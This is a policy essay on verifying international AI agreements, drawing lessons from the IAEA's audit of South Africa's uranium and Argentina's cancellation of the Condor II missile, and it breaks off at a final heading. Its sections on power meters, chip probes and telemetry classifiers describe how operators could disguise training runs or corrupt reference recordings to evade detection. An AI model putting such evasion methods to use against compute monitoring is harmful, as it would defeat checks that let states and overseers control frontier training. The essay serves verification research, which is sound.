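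The main difficulty was the depleted uranium left as waste. South Africa had measured its enriched uranium carefully but kept poor track of this waste, which it thought almost worthless. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, estimates that the Y plant made about 990 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which was 68% uranium-235 on average. If the waste contained 0.45% uranium-235, an illustrative figure, making that product would have taken about 256 tonnes of natural uranium and left 255 tonnes of waste. Recording the waste as 0.43% would then have left 51 kilograms of uranium-235 unaccounted for, roughly the amount in one South African bomb.

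Because the balance could not settle the matter, the inspectors also worked out how much the Y plant could have produced. South Africa first offered only the plant's operating records, and the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that the team asked for more. The team received the accounts of both plants, the import history, and the Y plant's electricity consumption since 1980. The safeguards agreement required a state to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

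Inspectors then went through thousands of daily records showing which parts of the plant had been running, how much uranium had gone in, and how much had come out and at what enrichment. They used technical reports to help estimate chemical losses peculiar to the process. The inspector in charge told PNNL that he gave his own estimate of what the plant could reasonably have made before he learned the declared figure. His estimate was consistent with that figure.

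South Africa could in theory have forged the records. The team took samples of the originals to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which tested the ink and paper and all confirmed the records' age. The inspector had never doubted the records, because they showed the operators' personal habits, which he thought nobody could fake over 15 years.

The discrepancies turned out to have innocent causes. At the Y plant, the team resolved most of the discrepancy by re-examining old records, particularly those of uranium recovered from the equipment after the plant shut down. At the Z plant, the operating records showed far more uranium-235 going into the waste store than the accounts did. Baeckmann and colleagues explain that the accountants had used inaccurate nominal values for part of the plant's life. Samples from the waste containers confirmed the operating records.

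A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove cheating. North Korea, by contrast, responded to a similar mismatch by announcing that it would leave the treaty.

### What de Klerk's disclosure changed

In 1992, acting partly on information from other governments, the inspectors asked to see a military site at Vastrap in the Kalahari desert and an abandoned building at Pelindaba. Officials willingly took them to both but claimed not to know exactly what had happened there. That September, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of nuclear testing at Vastrap. South Africa had never tested a bomb there, but it had dug two shafts to do so. The IAEA also reported no evidence that the declared list of facilities and material was incomplete. South Africa seems to have declared its uranium honestly while hiding what it had done with it.

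De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993. His government had finished destroying most of the programme's secret documents the day before. The IAEA added weapons experts to its team, which spent the next five months checking whether the programme had ended. The team audited every recorded transfer of weapons-grade uranium between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, and concluded that Armscor had returned all of it. It also interviewed the main staff, and compared the serial numbers on surviving bomb parts with logbooks of how Armscor had built each device.

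South Africa promised in writing to give access "anytime, anyplace". The team visited sites that the government had not listed, including a disused coal mine where the first device had been stored.

The team and the government agreed that the test shafts would count as useless once restoring them was harder or more expensive than digging new ones. Armscor first dumped in sand and barrels of concrete, but the falling sand trapped air, which roared back up the shaft. Armscor finished the work in July 1993 while inspectors watched.

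In September 1993 the IAEA concluded that the Y plant's possible output matched the declared amount, and found nothing to suggest that sensitive parts of the weapons programme remained usable. It resolved the Z plant's discrepancy later. By then the agency had carried out more than 150 inspections of individual sites.

### Cooperation and its limits

The inspector who reconstructed the Y plant's output said that without help from the people who had run it, "we would've had no chance". In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) compares South Africa with Iraq, where he also worked as an inspector. The UN gave inspectors in Iraq the right to go anywhere and question anyone, but Iraq resisted and the work became a long confrontation. In South Africa, investigating the weapons took only about 30 person-days in the field, although reconciling the uranium figures took hundreds.

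South Africa had unusual reasons to cooperate, since it had chosen to end the programme and wanted others to believe that it had. Cooperation alone was weak evidence, because the officials who opened the doors at Vastrap in 1992 were still hiding the site's purpose. The agreement between production logs, electricity use, accounts and physical samples was much stronger evidence, because a forger would have had to make them all consistent over 15 years.

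Some uncertainty remained. Albright estimated that processing losses came to about 10 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or 1% of production. Each bomb had used about 55 kilograms. Thousands of waste drums also held small amounts, and measuring them slightly raised the declared stock. According to Kelley, some of that work continued until 2012, and 2010 was the first year for which the IAEA formally concluded that all of the country's nuclear material was accounted for and in peaceful use. Nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, or of how the first device was taken apart.

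South Africa also refused to discuss its foreign suppliers or its delivery systems. Kelley considers both restrictions reasonable and says they did not prevent inspectors from reaching a conclusion. In an AI agreement, refusing to discuss suppliers would do much more damage, because suppliers' records are the best independent check on how many chips a state has.

The inspectors helped to destroy evidence. After cross-checking the remaining weapons records, the inspectors took them into the desert by the truckload and burned them so that nobody could use them to build another bomb. In the late 1990s, the IAEA lost its own files on the visits, and when they turned up in 2008, it shredded some of them. Kelley's first lesson for future inspectors is not to destroy evidence before analysing it thoroughly.

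### A balance sheet for chips

No state has yet declared its AI chips to international inspectors, so the rest of this section relies on proposals and calculations. Chips are in some ways easier to account for than uranium, because they can be counted individually, they don't leave residue in pipes as uranium does during processing, and only a few companies make the best ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites.

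Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip and server makers, then compare them with what owners declare. The figures below are invented to show how this might work.

| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Delivered to the state, by makers' and sellers' records | 120,000 |
| Counted by inspectors at declared sites | 98,000 |
| Exported again, with matching records abroad | 8,000 |
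| Retired, with proof of destruction | 9,000 |
| Missing (deliveries minus the other three) | 5,000 |

At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s perform 2 × 10^18 operations per second. They would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in about six days and 10^26 FLOP in about 19 months.

As in South Africa, the gap might have an innocent explanation. Suppose the owners find convincing evidence that they scrapped 3,800 of the missing chips. The remaining 1,200 are only 1% of deliveries, but they could still perform 10^24 FLOP in 24 days.

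The accuracy that inspectors need depends heavily on the compute threshold. One H100 performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. Missing chips would therefore need to number about 7,900, or 6.6% of deliveries, to reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, and inspectors could tolerate a gap of up to that size. South Africa's uranium accounts needed similar accuracy, since one bomb's worth was between 5% and 6% of production. For a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the tolerable gap falls to 79 chips, or 0.07%. An inventory could plausibly support a ban at the higher threshold, but at the lower one it would need much more support from other kinds of inspection.

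Smuggling makes this harder because it makes the first line of the table unreliable. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably reached China illegally, a range far wider than any gap in this example. Retired chips are also a problem, since someone might repair them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction. The rule for the Kalahari shafts would work here too. A chip would count as retired once repairing it would cost more than replacing it.

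### Searching for undeclared sites

If chips are missing, inspectors have to look for them. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 5,000 of them need about 3.5 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues consider satellite and aerial images very useful for finding sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful at 1,000, and they expect power monitoring to help only with the larger sites. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity to confirm that these sites are what they appear to be.

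The search for smaller clusters would depend more on purchase records and informants. Data centres need cooling engineers, electricians and hardware suppliers as well as AI researchers, and any of them might report a hidden cluster. The draft agreement would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

The agreement also sets deadlines for registering clusters. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents must be registered on day one, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters, just above 16, have two years. Each deadline falls shortly before a cluster of that size could reach 10^24 FLOP at the speed the drafters assume. The order is sensible, but it relies on no secret run being under way when the agreement starts.

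On paper, the draft's inspectors would have weaker rights than the team in South Africa had. A state would have to admit them to a suspected site within 24 hours, but they could make at most 20 such visits a year to any one country. The agreement's executive council would also have to approve each visit by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The drafters expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well. A smaller state outside the council would have no veto. A state making a one-sided pledge could copy South Africa's promise.

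### Records of past training runs

A training run leaves traces much like those of an enrichment plant. Data centres log which job used which chips and when, and they also have repair records and electricity bills. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could multiply the number of chips by the hours since installation, subtract the chip-hours recorded for jobs, idle time and repairs, and see whether enough remain to have trained an undeclared model.

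The amount of unexplained computing time can be large even when the records are good. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides about 175 million chip-hours over two years. If inspectors cannot account for 5% of them, those hours are enough for about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 60% of GPT-4's estimated training compute.

Computer logs are easier to rewrite than South Africa's 15 years of handwritten sheets, and inspectors can't check their age by dating the ink. Records held by someone else, such as the power company's bills, would be more trustworthy. Inspectors in South Africa were lucky that the old files still existed, and an AI agreement should not count on that. Governments could agree to preserve logs as soon as negotiations begin, well before inspectors arrive. Checking what declared chips do from then on is a separate problem.

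### Copied weights

A trained model has no material balance for inspectors to check. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Copying them uses up nothing scarce and leaves the original unchanged. A state could delete its declared copy in front of inspectors and keep another that no inventory would reveal. It could also keep the training code, which takes up even less space, and its engineers would remember much of what they learned.

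South Africa's bomb designs posed a similar problem. Perricos admits that people who knew the designs must still exist, and that nobody can rule out hidden copies of the papers. The risk was smaller because a design is useless without tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and inspectors were monitoring all the uranium they knew of.

Weights are closer to the finished weapon than to the design, because a state needs few chips to run them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 16 H100s that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored could barely hold the trillion-parameter model. Chip limits would still restrict how many users a hidden model could serve and how much more it could be trained.

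Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre, then monitoring it closely. This could work for models trained after inspectors arrive, but it cannot recover a copy that someone made earlier. A state's pledge is therefore much easier to verify if it has never trained a frontier model. If it has, its partners should assume that a copy survives and set its chip limit according to what it could do starting from that model.

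## A pledging state's data centres: verifying that they do not train frontier models

A state that has renounced frontier training might declare a data centre with 50,000 H100-equivalents and say that the site will only run existing models and train small ones. At 40% utilisation, the site could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours and 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. Inspectors therefore have to establish what the chips are being used for, as well as how many there are.

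Inspectors can check an enrichment plant's past activity by taking a sample. Reactor fuel and weapons material contain different shares of uranium-235, and the difference lasts, so a plant that has broken the rules may still hold the evidence. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that computations leave no such physical trace. A chip that has spent two months training a forbidden model looks the same as one that has been answering questions. Nuclear inspectors can also time their visits by a state's breakout time, but nobody can predict AI progress well enough to do the same for data centres. At the imagined site, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would fit between two daily visits. Data-centre inspectors therefore need to monitor the chips while they work, or obtain records that the operator cannot alter later.

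### Inspectors on site

Inspectors could start work at the site immediately. Scher and Thiergart describe visits in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could also check serial numbers, trace cables and supervise repairs. Seven of the eight proposals for verifying AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) include on-site inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power station since 1978, offers a good precedent (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

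A resident inspector can see how many chips there are, how they are connected and whether they are on, but not what they are computing. Knowing whether chips are on still allows a crude fallback. Where other methods leave too much doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the operator power chips down while inspectors check continuously that they stay off. If the state needed only 10,000 chips for its public services, the other 40,000 could stay off until better methods were ready. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on the 10,000 chips would take 290 days, instead of 58 on all 50,000.

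### Reading the power supply

Training and inference draw power differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then draw less power while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Inference doesn't follow this pattern because users' requests start and finish at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter on a data centre's main supply. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, taken twice a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an inspector who acted on each one separately would face about three false alarms a day. Combining the periods cut this to roughly one in a thousand days, and the method still caught 87% of runs within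 a day when the operator used the best disguise the researchers found. In small experiments, that disguise made training take 93% more compute.

They have not yet tried the method at a real data centre. It also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, and the small-scale training the state is allowed to do has the same rhythm. The simulations included small jobs that used a tenth of the power. If permitted training used much more than that, inspectors might not be able to tell whether an alarm came from a permitted or a forbidden job.

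Total energy use is a poor guide to how much computing the site has done, because the energy needed for one operation varies with the precision of the arithmetic, the numbers involved and the chip's settings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this variation on Nvidia's A100, an older chip, and calculated how much hidden work even a perfect meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, the limit was 116% of what the chips could do at the declared precision; it can exceed 100% because less precise arithmetic is faster. The researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. Several extra restrictions, including re-running the declared work, lowered the worst-case limit to 5.9%.

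If H100s behave like A100s, 5.9% at a site this large comes to about 9 × 10^25 operations a year, just under the 10^26 threshold and far above 10^24. An operator might not be able to use all of that for training, but energy readings cannot confirm compliance with a low threshold.

Sensors on individual chips give more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a later Nvidia chip, and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Once that data included some disguised training runs, the classifier caught at least 98% of training hidden by other disguises, with help from a rule written for the hardest one. The disguises slowed training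 by 28% to 69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but trained the monitor only on permitted work, to flag anything else. It caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method depends on a complete and accurate reference recording. If the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss training without any sign that it has failed.

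A false-alarm rate that is tolerable on one chip would overwhelm inspectors at a site with 50,000. If each chip raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the site would produce about 5,700 an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once, which is reasonable for detecting large training runs because they use many chips together.

Using the sensors that chips already have would be cheaper. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded measurements such as power, temperature and memory use once a second from nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If all 50,000 chips were running inference, it would produce about 1,500 false flags at any moment. It caught only 43% to 87% of training under the hardest disguises it had not seen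 before. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, which is the more relevant case for a large model.

Taking these readings does not slow the chip or expose its data. But the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so inspectors can rely on them only if the hardware prevents anyone from falsifying them. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. The newer studies have begun to run such tests, but only on single chips or machines with up to eight chips.

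### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors could also make a large training run impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Chips training a model together must exchange corrections to its weights at every step, roughly 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each. Inference mostly sends and receives text, which is far less data. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside.

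The imagined site would have about 390 such groups. If each could send one megabyte a second to the outside, it could send 100,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, but would need more than two days to send 200 gigabytes. Each group would still have about 10 terabytes of memory, enough to run a very large model or train a small one.

A group of 128 H100s working alone would need more than seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP and 62 years to reach 10^26. Slow links between groups are therefore very effective against the larger run, but the smaller one remains a real possibility. Inspectors can check the links without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think this method would need only minor changes to existing technology. The main threat to it is progress in training models with less communication, which would force inspectors to keep lowering the bandwidth limit.

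Inspectors may also want a record of the data entering and leaving the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world to record all the traffic. This would give inspectors evidence to compare with the operator's account, though it would not determine whether a job was allowed.

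### Re-running a sample of the work

Adding up chip-hours can reveal a forbidden run only if inspectors can trust the operator's log. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a way to test such records that much of the later work builds on:

1. During training, the developer saves the settings, the order of the data and copies of the weights at regular intervals. Shavit calls this a training transcript.
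2. The developer gives inspectors a hash of the transcript, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the files.
3. Inspectors choose some intervals at random. On a cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside, they repeat the training from the saved weights at the start of each interval.
4. They compare the result with the saved weights at the end. Small differences are normal, because hardware does not repeat a calculation perfectly, but large ones suggest a false record.

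The developer's data and weights stay inside the trusted cluster, and inspectors learn only whether the check succeeded and whether the run followed the rules. They could check inference similarly, by rerunning a sample of users' requests.

Because the choice is random, inspectors don't need to repeat much of the work. The number of checks they need follows from a simple formula:

checks = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

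Here p is the desired chance of catching a violation, and q is the chance that a single random check reveals it. At the hypothetical site, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 16% of the year's chip-hours. If the operator logged the run as something else, 14 random checks, each covering the same amount of chip time, would have a 90% chance of finding a false entry. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use only 0.16% of the chip-hours, so a 90% chance of detection would require more than 1,400 checks.

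Checking transcripts by re-running the work assumes that this always exposes a false entry. In 2023 Shavit called secure transcript checking an unsolved problem, and other researchers had already fooled earlier methods. Scher and Thiergart call a cluster that both sides trust "a tall order", since neither side can risk the other using it to steal a model.

### Security features on the chip

An operator could also leave a job out of the log. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupt the chip at random and save a hash of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and ask the operator for a transcript that explains each saved hash. They would also look for tampering, because an owner with unlimited physical access can probably defeat a chip's protections but would find it hard to hide the damage.

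The formula above also gives the number of chips to examine. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and aims for a 90% chance of catching a run of at least twice the compute threshold within 30 days of its end. On those assumptions, inspectors at the imagined site would need to examine about 38 chips a year to enforce a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and about 3,800 for 10^24. Shavit expects one inspector to handle at least 1,000 chips a year, so four people could examine even the larger number. Shavit estimated that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA's 280 in 2021.

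Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would rather block forbidden work than discover it afterwards. They describe a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG, in which a secure processor monitors what goes into and out of an AI chip. The processor could stop the chip from joining a training run above a compute threshold, and the chip would disable itself if anyone tried to tamper with it. The processor would enforce the rules locally, without sending details of the work to anyone.

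A state that accepted such chips would want to know who could change the rules in them, because a supplier with sole control over those rules could shut down the state's AI services. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would require a quorum of the parties to approve each update and would publish the design so that anyone could examine it. They also suggest using the chips to support a bargain in which states receive subsidised use of leading models in return for restraint.

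Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. But they doubted that current chips could withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. A pledging government would own the building and could spend years studying the chips, so inspectors would still need to examine some of the chips in person.

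### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Most of these methods work best when training and inference are separate. In reinforcement learning they alternate, because the model has to generate attempts at a task before the developer can adjust its weights. Chips do the same kind of work when the model generates these attempts as when it answers a customer.

By the earlier rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer generates ten attempts for every one it trains on, generation accounts for 20 of every 26 operations, or 77%. Generation usually uses chips less efficiently too, so its share of chip time is even larger. An inspector could therefore watch most of the site's chips for hours and find only inference, even while the site was making a model more capable.

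Training can be hard to detect when it is mixed into inference. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, a basic classifier caught between 52% and 60% of such training. Once the classifier had been trained on other disguises, including similar ones, it caught 87% to 100%. Memory snapshots may work better, because weights stay fixed during ordinary inference but change after every round of reinforcement learning. Checking the training transcript is harder. Shavit suggests that developers register their training data in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of that data during training.

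MIRI's draft agreement leaves open whether generating attempts is part of a training run, so better sensors cannot settle how much of this computing counts towards the threshold. If generating attempts is excluded, the operator in the example above could do more than four times as much computing before reaching the threshold.

### What could start now

The table shows what each method would require of the operator and how close it is to use.

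| Method | What the operator reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Number of chips and layout of the site | Available now |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Cabling and network equipment | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Meter on the main power supply | When the site appears to be training | Suitable meters exist; detection tested only in simulation |
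| Probes on individual chips | Type of work on each chip | Tested on one chip at a time |
| Chips' built-in sensors | Type of work on each chip | Needs hardware that prevents false readings |
| Re-running sampled work | Code, data and weights, inside a trusted cluster only | Needs that cluster and more secure methods |
| Memory snapshots | Hashes, plus transcripts inside a trusted cluster | Needs new firmware and secure chips; many older chips may be unsuitable |
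| FlexHEGs | Little beyond compliance with the rules | Under two years for one version, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate |

An agreement that began tomorrow would have to rely mainly on the first two rows and on keeping spare chips switched off. Evidence from cables, cameras and meters, like a chip inventory, would support a ban at 10^26 FLOP much better than one at 10^24, because a 10^26 run needs many connected chips for weeks.

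Scher and Thiergart found that most verification methods would need years of research, but that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. This could help a smaller state that makes a one-sided pledge. Such a state has fewer AI secrets to protect than the United States or China, so it could let inspectors read code and question engineers while the verification hardware is still in development.

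The overhead of verification will also affect what governments accept. Saving snapshots and transcripts takes computing time and a lot of storage, and Shavit argues that developers would comply much more readily if the overhead were 1% rather than 20%.

### Checking limits on research

A pledge that also restricted research would be harder to verify, because there may be no large cluster to monitor. Scher cites Barnett's finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to devise about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The imagined site has more than 6,000 times as many, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster as small as eight.

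Scher lists 28 possible measures and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could start using both immediately. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies, Scher prefers automated tools that would search code for forbidden research and report only possible violations.

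The declared data centre would still matter, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. Inspectors could require the operator to submit the code for every training job, and could check it for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might then invent a method on eight chips but be unable to develop it further on the state's 50,000. Scher expects a legal ban to reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative.

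These measures become weaker if AI models can do the research themselves. A secret project would then need chips but few human experts, so fewer people could report it. To keep the declared site's own models from doing such research, inspectors would have to restrict the site to approved models or screen users' prompts and the models' answers. Scher warns that governments could misuse such monitoring for political repression. A state might reasonably let foreign inspectors count its chips but refuse to let them screen its citizens' conversations.

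## Argentina's Condor II: cancelling a missile to join a supplier group

A state that already had a frontier AI project would have to close it, or convert it to permitted work, before inspectors could move to routine monitoring. Argentina faced a similar task in the early 1990s with the Condor II, a ballistic missile that its air force was developing with foreign money and parts. The government cancelled the missile in 1991, gave the factory and staff to a civilian space agency, and sent parts abroad for destruction. In late 1993 Argentina joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the group of supplier countries that had helped to stop the project.

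### A missile that depended on foreign suppliers

The air force began its rocket programme in 1979, but the Condor II grew out of Argentina's defeat by Britain in the Falklands War of 1982. Busso's *La relación Argentina-Estados Unidos en la post-guerra fría*, a study of the decision to cancel the missile, describes how fifty officers spent two months after the war planning the air force of the year 2000. They did not accept that they had lost militarily and wanted to stop depending on foreign weapons.

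The Condor II was meant to carry about 500 kilograms as far as 1,000 kilometres, which Argentine engineers could not achieve without foreign help. The German aerospace company MBB supplied expertise, at first directly and later through a Swiss-based affiliate called Consen. Italian firms provided fuel technology, a French firm worked on guidance, and an Austrian-German firm built the factory at Falda del Carmen, near Córdoba.

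Busso puts the air force's own spending at about $300 million. Middle Eastern buyers were to provide much more. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Argentina Missile Chronology* (2010), an Egyptian delegation acting for Iraq signed a $3.2 billion agreement in Buenos Aires in October 1984. Egypt and Iraq would each get 200 missiles and the factories to make more. Argentine ministers later contradicted each other about whether Iraq had paid anything.

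### The suppliers' group

The United States and its six G7 partners announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) explains that the seven governments wanted to control missiles able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They took 500 kilograms as the minimum weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as the distance that mattered in the most compact regions where a nuclear war might occur.

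The members share a list of controlled items in two categories. Category I covers complete rockets above that limit and their main parts, such as engines and guidance sets. Members should almost never export these, and should never export the factories that make them. Category II covers fuels, materials and components that also have civilian uses, and members decide case by case whether to export them. Satellite launchers fall under Category I because they use nearly the same technology as ballistic missiles.

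The MTCR calls itself an informal political understanding. It has no binding obligations, inspectors or secretariat, and each government applies the rules through its own export laws. The weakness of this arrangement soon showed. In the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that the Condor II project was being supplied by companies in several member states, and in Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined.

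The members then tightened their controls. At their first policy meeting, in September 1988, they stressed the need to restrain the Condor II, which Argentina said was for launching satellites. American agents had exposed an Egyptian smuggling network that June, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency later doubted that the missile could be completed without the network. Egypt had ended its cooperation with Iraq on the missile by September 1989. By November 1990 the Consen companies were going out of business.

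### Three years of endings

Carlos Menem became president of Argentina in July 1989. That September, US President George H. W. Bush urged him to suspend the Condor II program, and a Pentagon official told the head of the Argentine air force that Argentina would get no American credits or assistance unless it did so. Menem replied in public that Argentina could develop the rocket for peaceful purposes, as the great powers did.

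In April 1990 Argentina's defence minister announced that the project was "frozen", for political reasons and lack of money. When the air force chief told Reginald Bartholomew of the State Department in May that the project had died, Bartholomew answered, "Yes, the project has died many times, but still it continues dying." Work did continue, and in July the air force fired one stage of the missile more than 160 kilometres, although the complete missile never flew.

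Menem signed a secret decree that month dissolving the company set up to develop and export the technology. In January 1991 a dozen American officials toured the missile sites and left unconvinced that work had ended. Menem's ministers argued bitterly that spring. The argument ended on 28 May 1991, when he signed the Government of Argentina's *Decreto Nacional Nº 995/91* (1991), which ordered the "complete and irreversible" cancellation of the Condor II.

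The decree also created CONAE, a civilian space agency that answered directly to the president, and transferred the missile's scientists, factory and materials to it. The defence ministry had 30 days to make an inventory. But under the decree officials could dismantle, convert or disable each part depending on its possible peaceful uses, which left room for two years of dispute. In August CONAE's head said that nobody had talked about destroying anything. The air force obstructed the inventory into early 1992.

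Fourteen solid-fuel first stages were still in storage at Falda del Carmen in August 1992. The government was reluctant to blow them up there because a million people in Córdoba, an opposition stronghold, would have heard the explosions. Instead, in January 1993 it sent 41 containers of parts to Rota in Spain, to be shipped on to the United States and destroyed.

The United States complained that key parts were missing. The air force chief said in March that the Condor II had never had a computerised guidance system. In September the government shipped two electronic guidance systems and three computers that hard-line air force officers had been withholding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993). The defence minister, Oscar Camilión, said the dismantling was "all finished".

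### What happened to the parts

The table combines the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology with the newspaper's account. Several items remained in doubt even after Camilión's statement.

| Item | Where it went | What was in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Engines in Argentina | 14 to Spain, January 1993 | Little; the accounts agree |
| Airframes | Spain, January 1993 | 30 in one account of the shipment, 17 in another |
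| Guidance systems | At least two to Spain, September 1993 | Whether the air force had received others from France |
| Engines exported to Egypt | 12 or 14, depending on the account | UN inspectors found two in Iraq; Camilión did not know where the rest were |
| Complete missiles | Two in a secret air force store, according to journalists in 1992 | The defence ministry denied it; the foreign ministry confirmed that two were still armed |
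| X-ray machine, fuel grinder and mixer | Still at the factory in late September 1993 | Argentina hoped to find civilian uses; the United States wanted them removed |
| Drawings and software | Not yet handed over in late September 1993 | Whether anyone kept copies |

No independent body ever reconciled the lists the way the IAEA did for South Africa's uranium. Spanish experts watched the first shipment being loaded, and Argentina invited MTCR members to examine the contents, but these steps could confirm only what was in the containers.

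The cancellation also came too late to recover what Argentina and its partners had already shared. In August 1993, UN inspectors in Iraq found three plants identical to those at Falda del Carmen. Camilión said the technology was mainly German and that Argentina had not transferred it. Whoever transferred it, destroying the Argentine parts did not affect the Iraqi plants, which UN inspectors could reach only because Iraq had lost the Gulf War.

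### What new members had to give up

In March 1993, MTCR members meeting in Canberra agreed to invite Argentina to join (MTCR, 1993). Its entry still depended on further arrangements, and in September the United States was offering to sponsor Argentina only if it handed over all the sensitive material. The MTCR's statement from Interlaken (1993) welcomed Argentina at the next meeting, which began on 29 November. The United States had therefore withheld part of the reward until the hidden guidance systems appeared.

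The United States published its general policy on new members on 27 September 1993, when Argentina's case was almost settled. The White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993) supported membership for countries that accepted international non-proliferation standards, enforced effective export controls and would "abandon offensive ballistic missile programs". A new member could keep a civilian rocket programme. The United States would not encourage new programmes, but it would consider, case by case, selling members parts for peaceful launchers. It would not support launchers in countries outside the group.

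Bowen compares this to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The policy also had a commercial purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Ease Export of Rocket Technology* (1993) reported that the White House was trying to balance weapons control with jobs in a struggling aerospace industry.

Washington did not apply its conditions uniformly. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021), new members without recognised nuclear-weapon status had to give up ballistic missiles above the 500-kilogram, 300-kilometre limit, but Ukraine kept its Scud missiles when it joined in 1998. South Africa also had to give up its satellite launcher, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*. A state considering a pledge to renounce frontier AI development would want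 the entry conditions written into the agreement, because a condition set by one powerful member can depend on how much that member wants the applicant to join.

### What Argentina got

Membership in the MTCR gave Argentina a vote in a group that decides by consensus, and some standing as a responsible supplier. It did not entitle Argentina to any technology, since the MTCR's guidelines apply equally to exports to members and non-members. The material benefits came from separate deals, mostly with the United States.

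Space cooperation was the most direct reward. In September 1990 an American diplomat had ruled out a joint satellite until Argentina clarified the status of the Condor. NASA and CONAE signed an agreement to develop one in August 1991, three months after the decree. NASA launched the satellite, SAC-B, in 1996, but a power failure in the rocket left it useless after a few orbits. A later Argentine satellite, SAC-C, was launched from California in 2000.

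In February 1993 the United States also agreed to let Argentina buy advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems, subject to controls on their use. The air force had announced the purchase of 40 American Skyhawk aircraft the previous May. Menem insisted that Argentina wanted nothing in return for its foreign policy, but his economy minister, Domingo Cavallo, had concluded that it could not get World Bank help with its debts while it kept the missile.

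### Why Argentina gave it up

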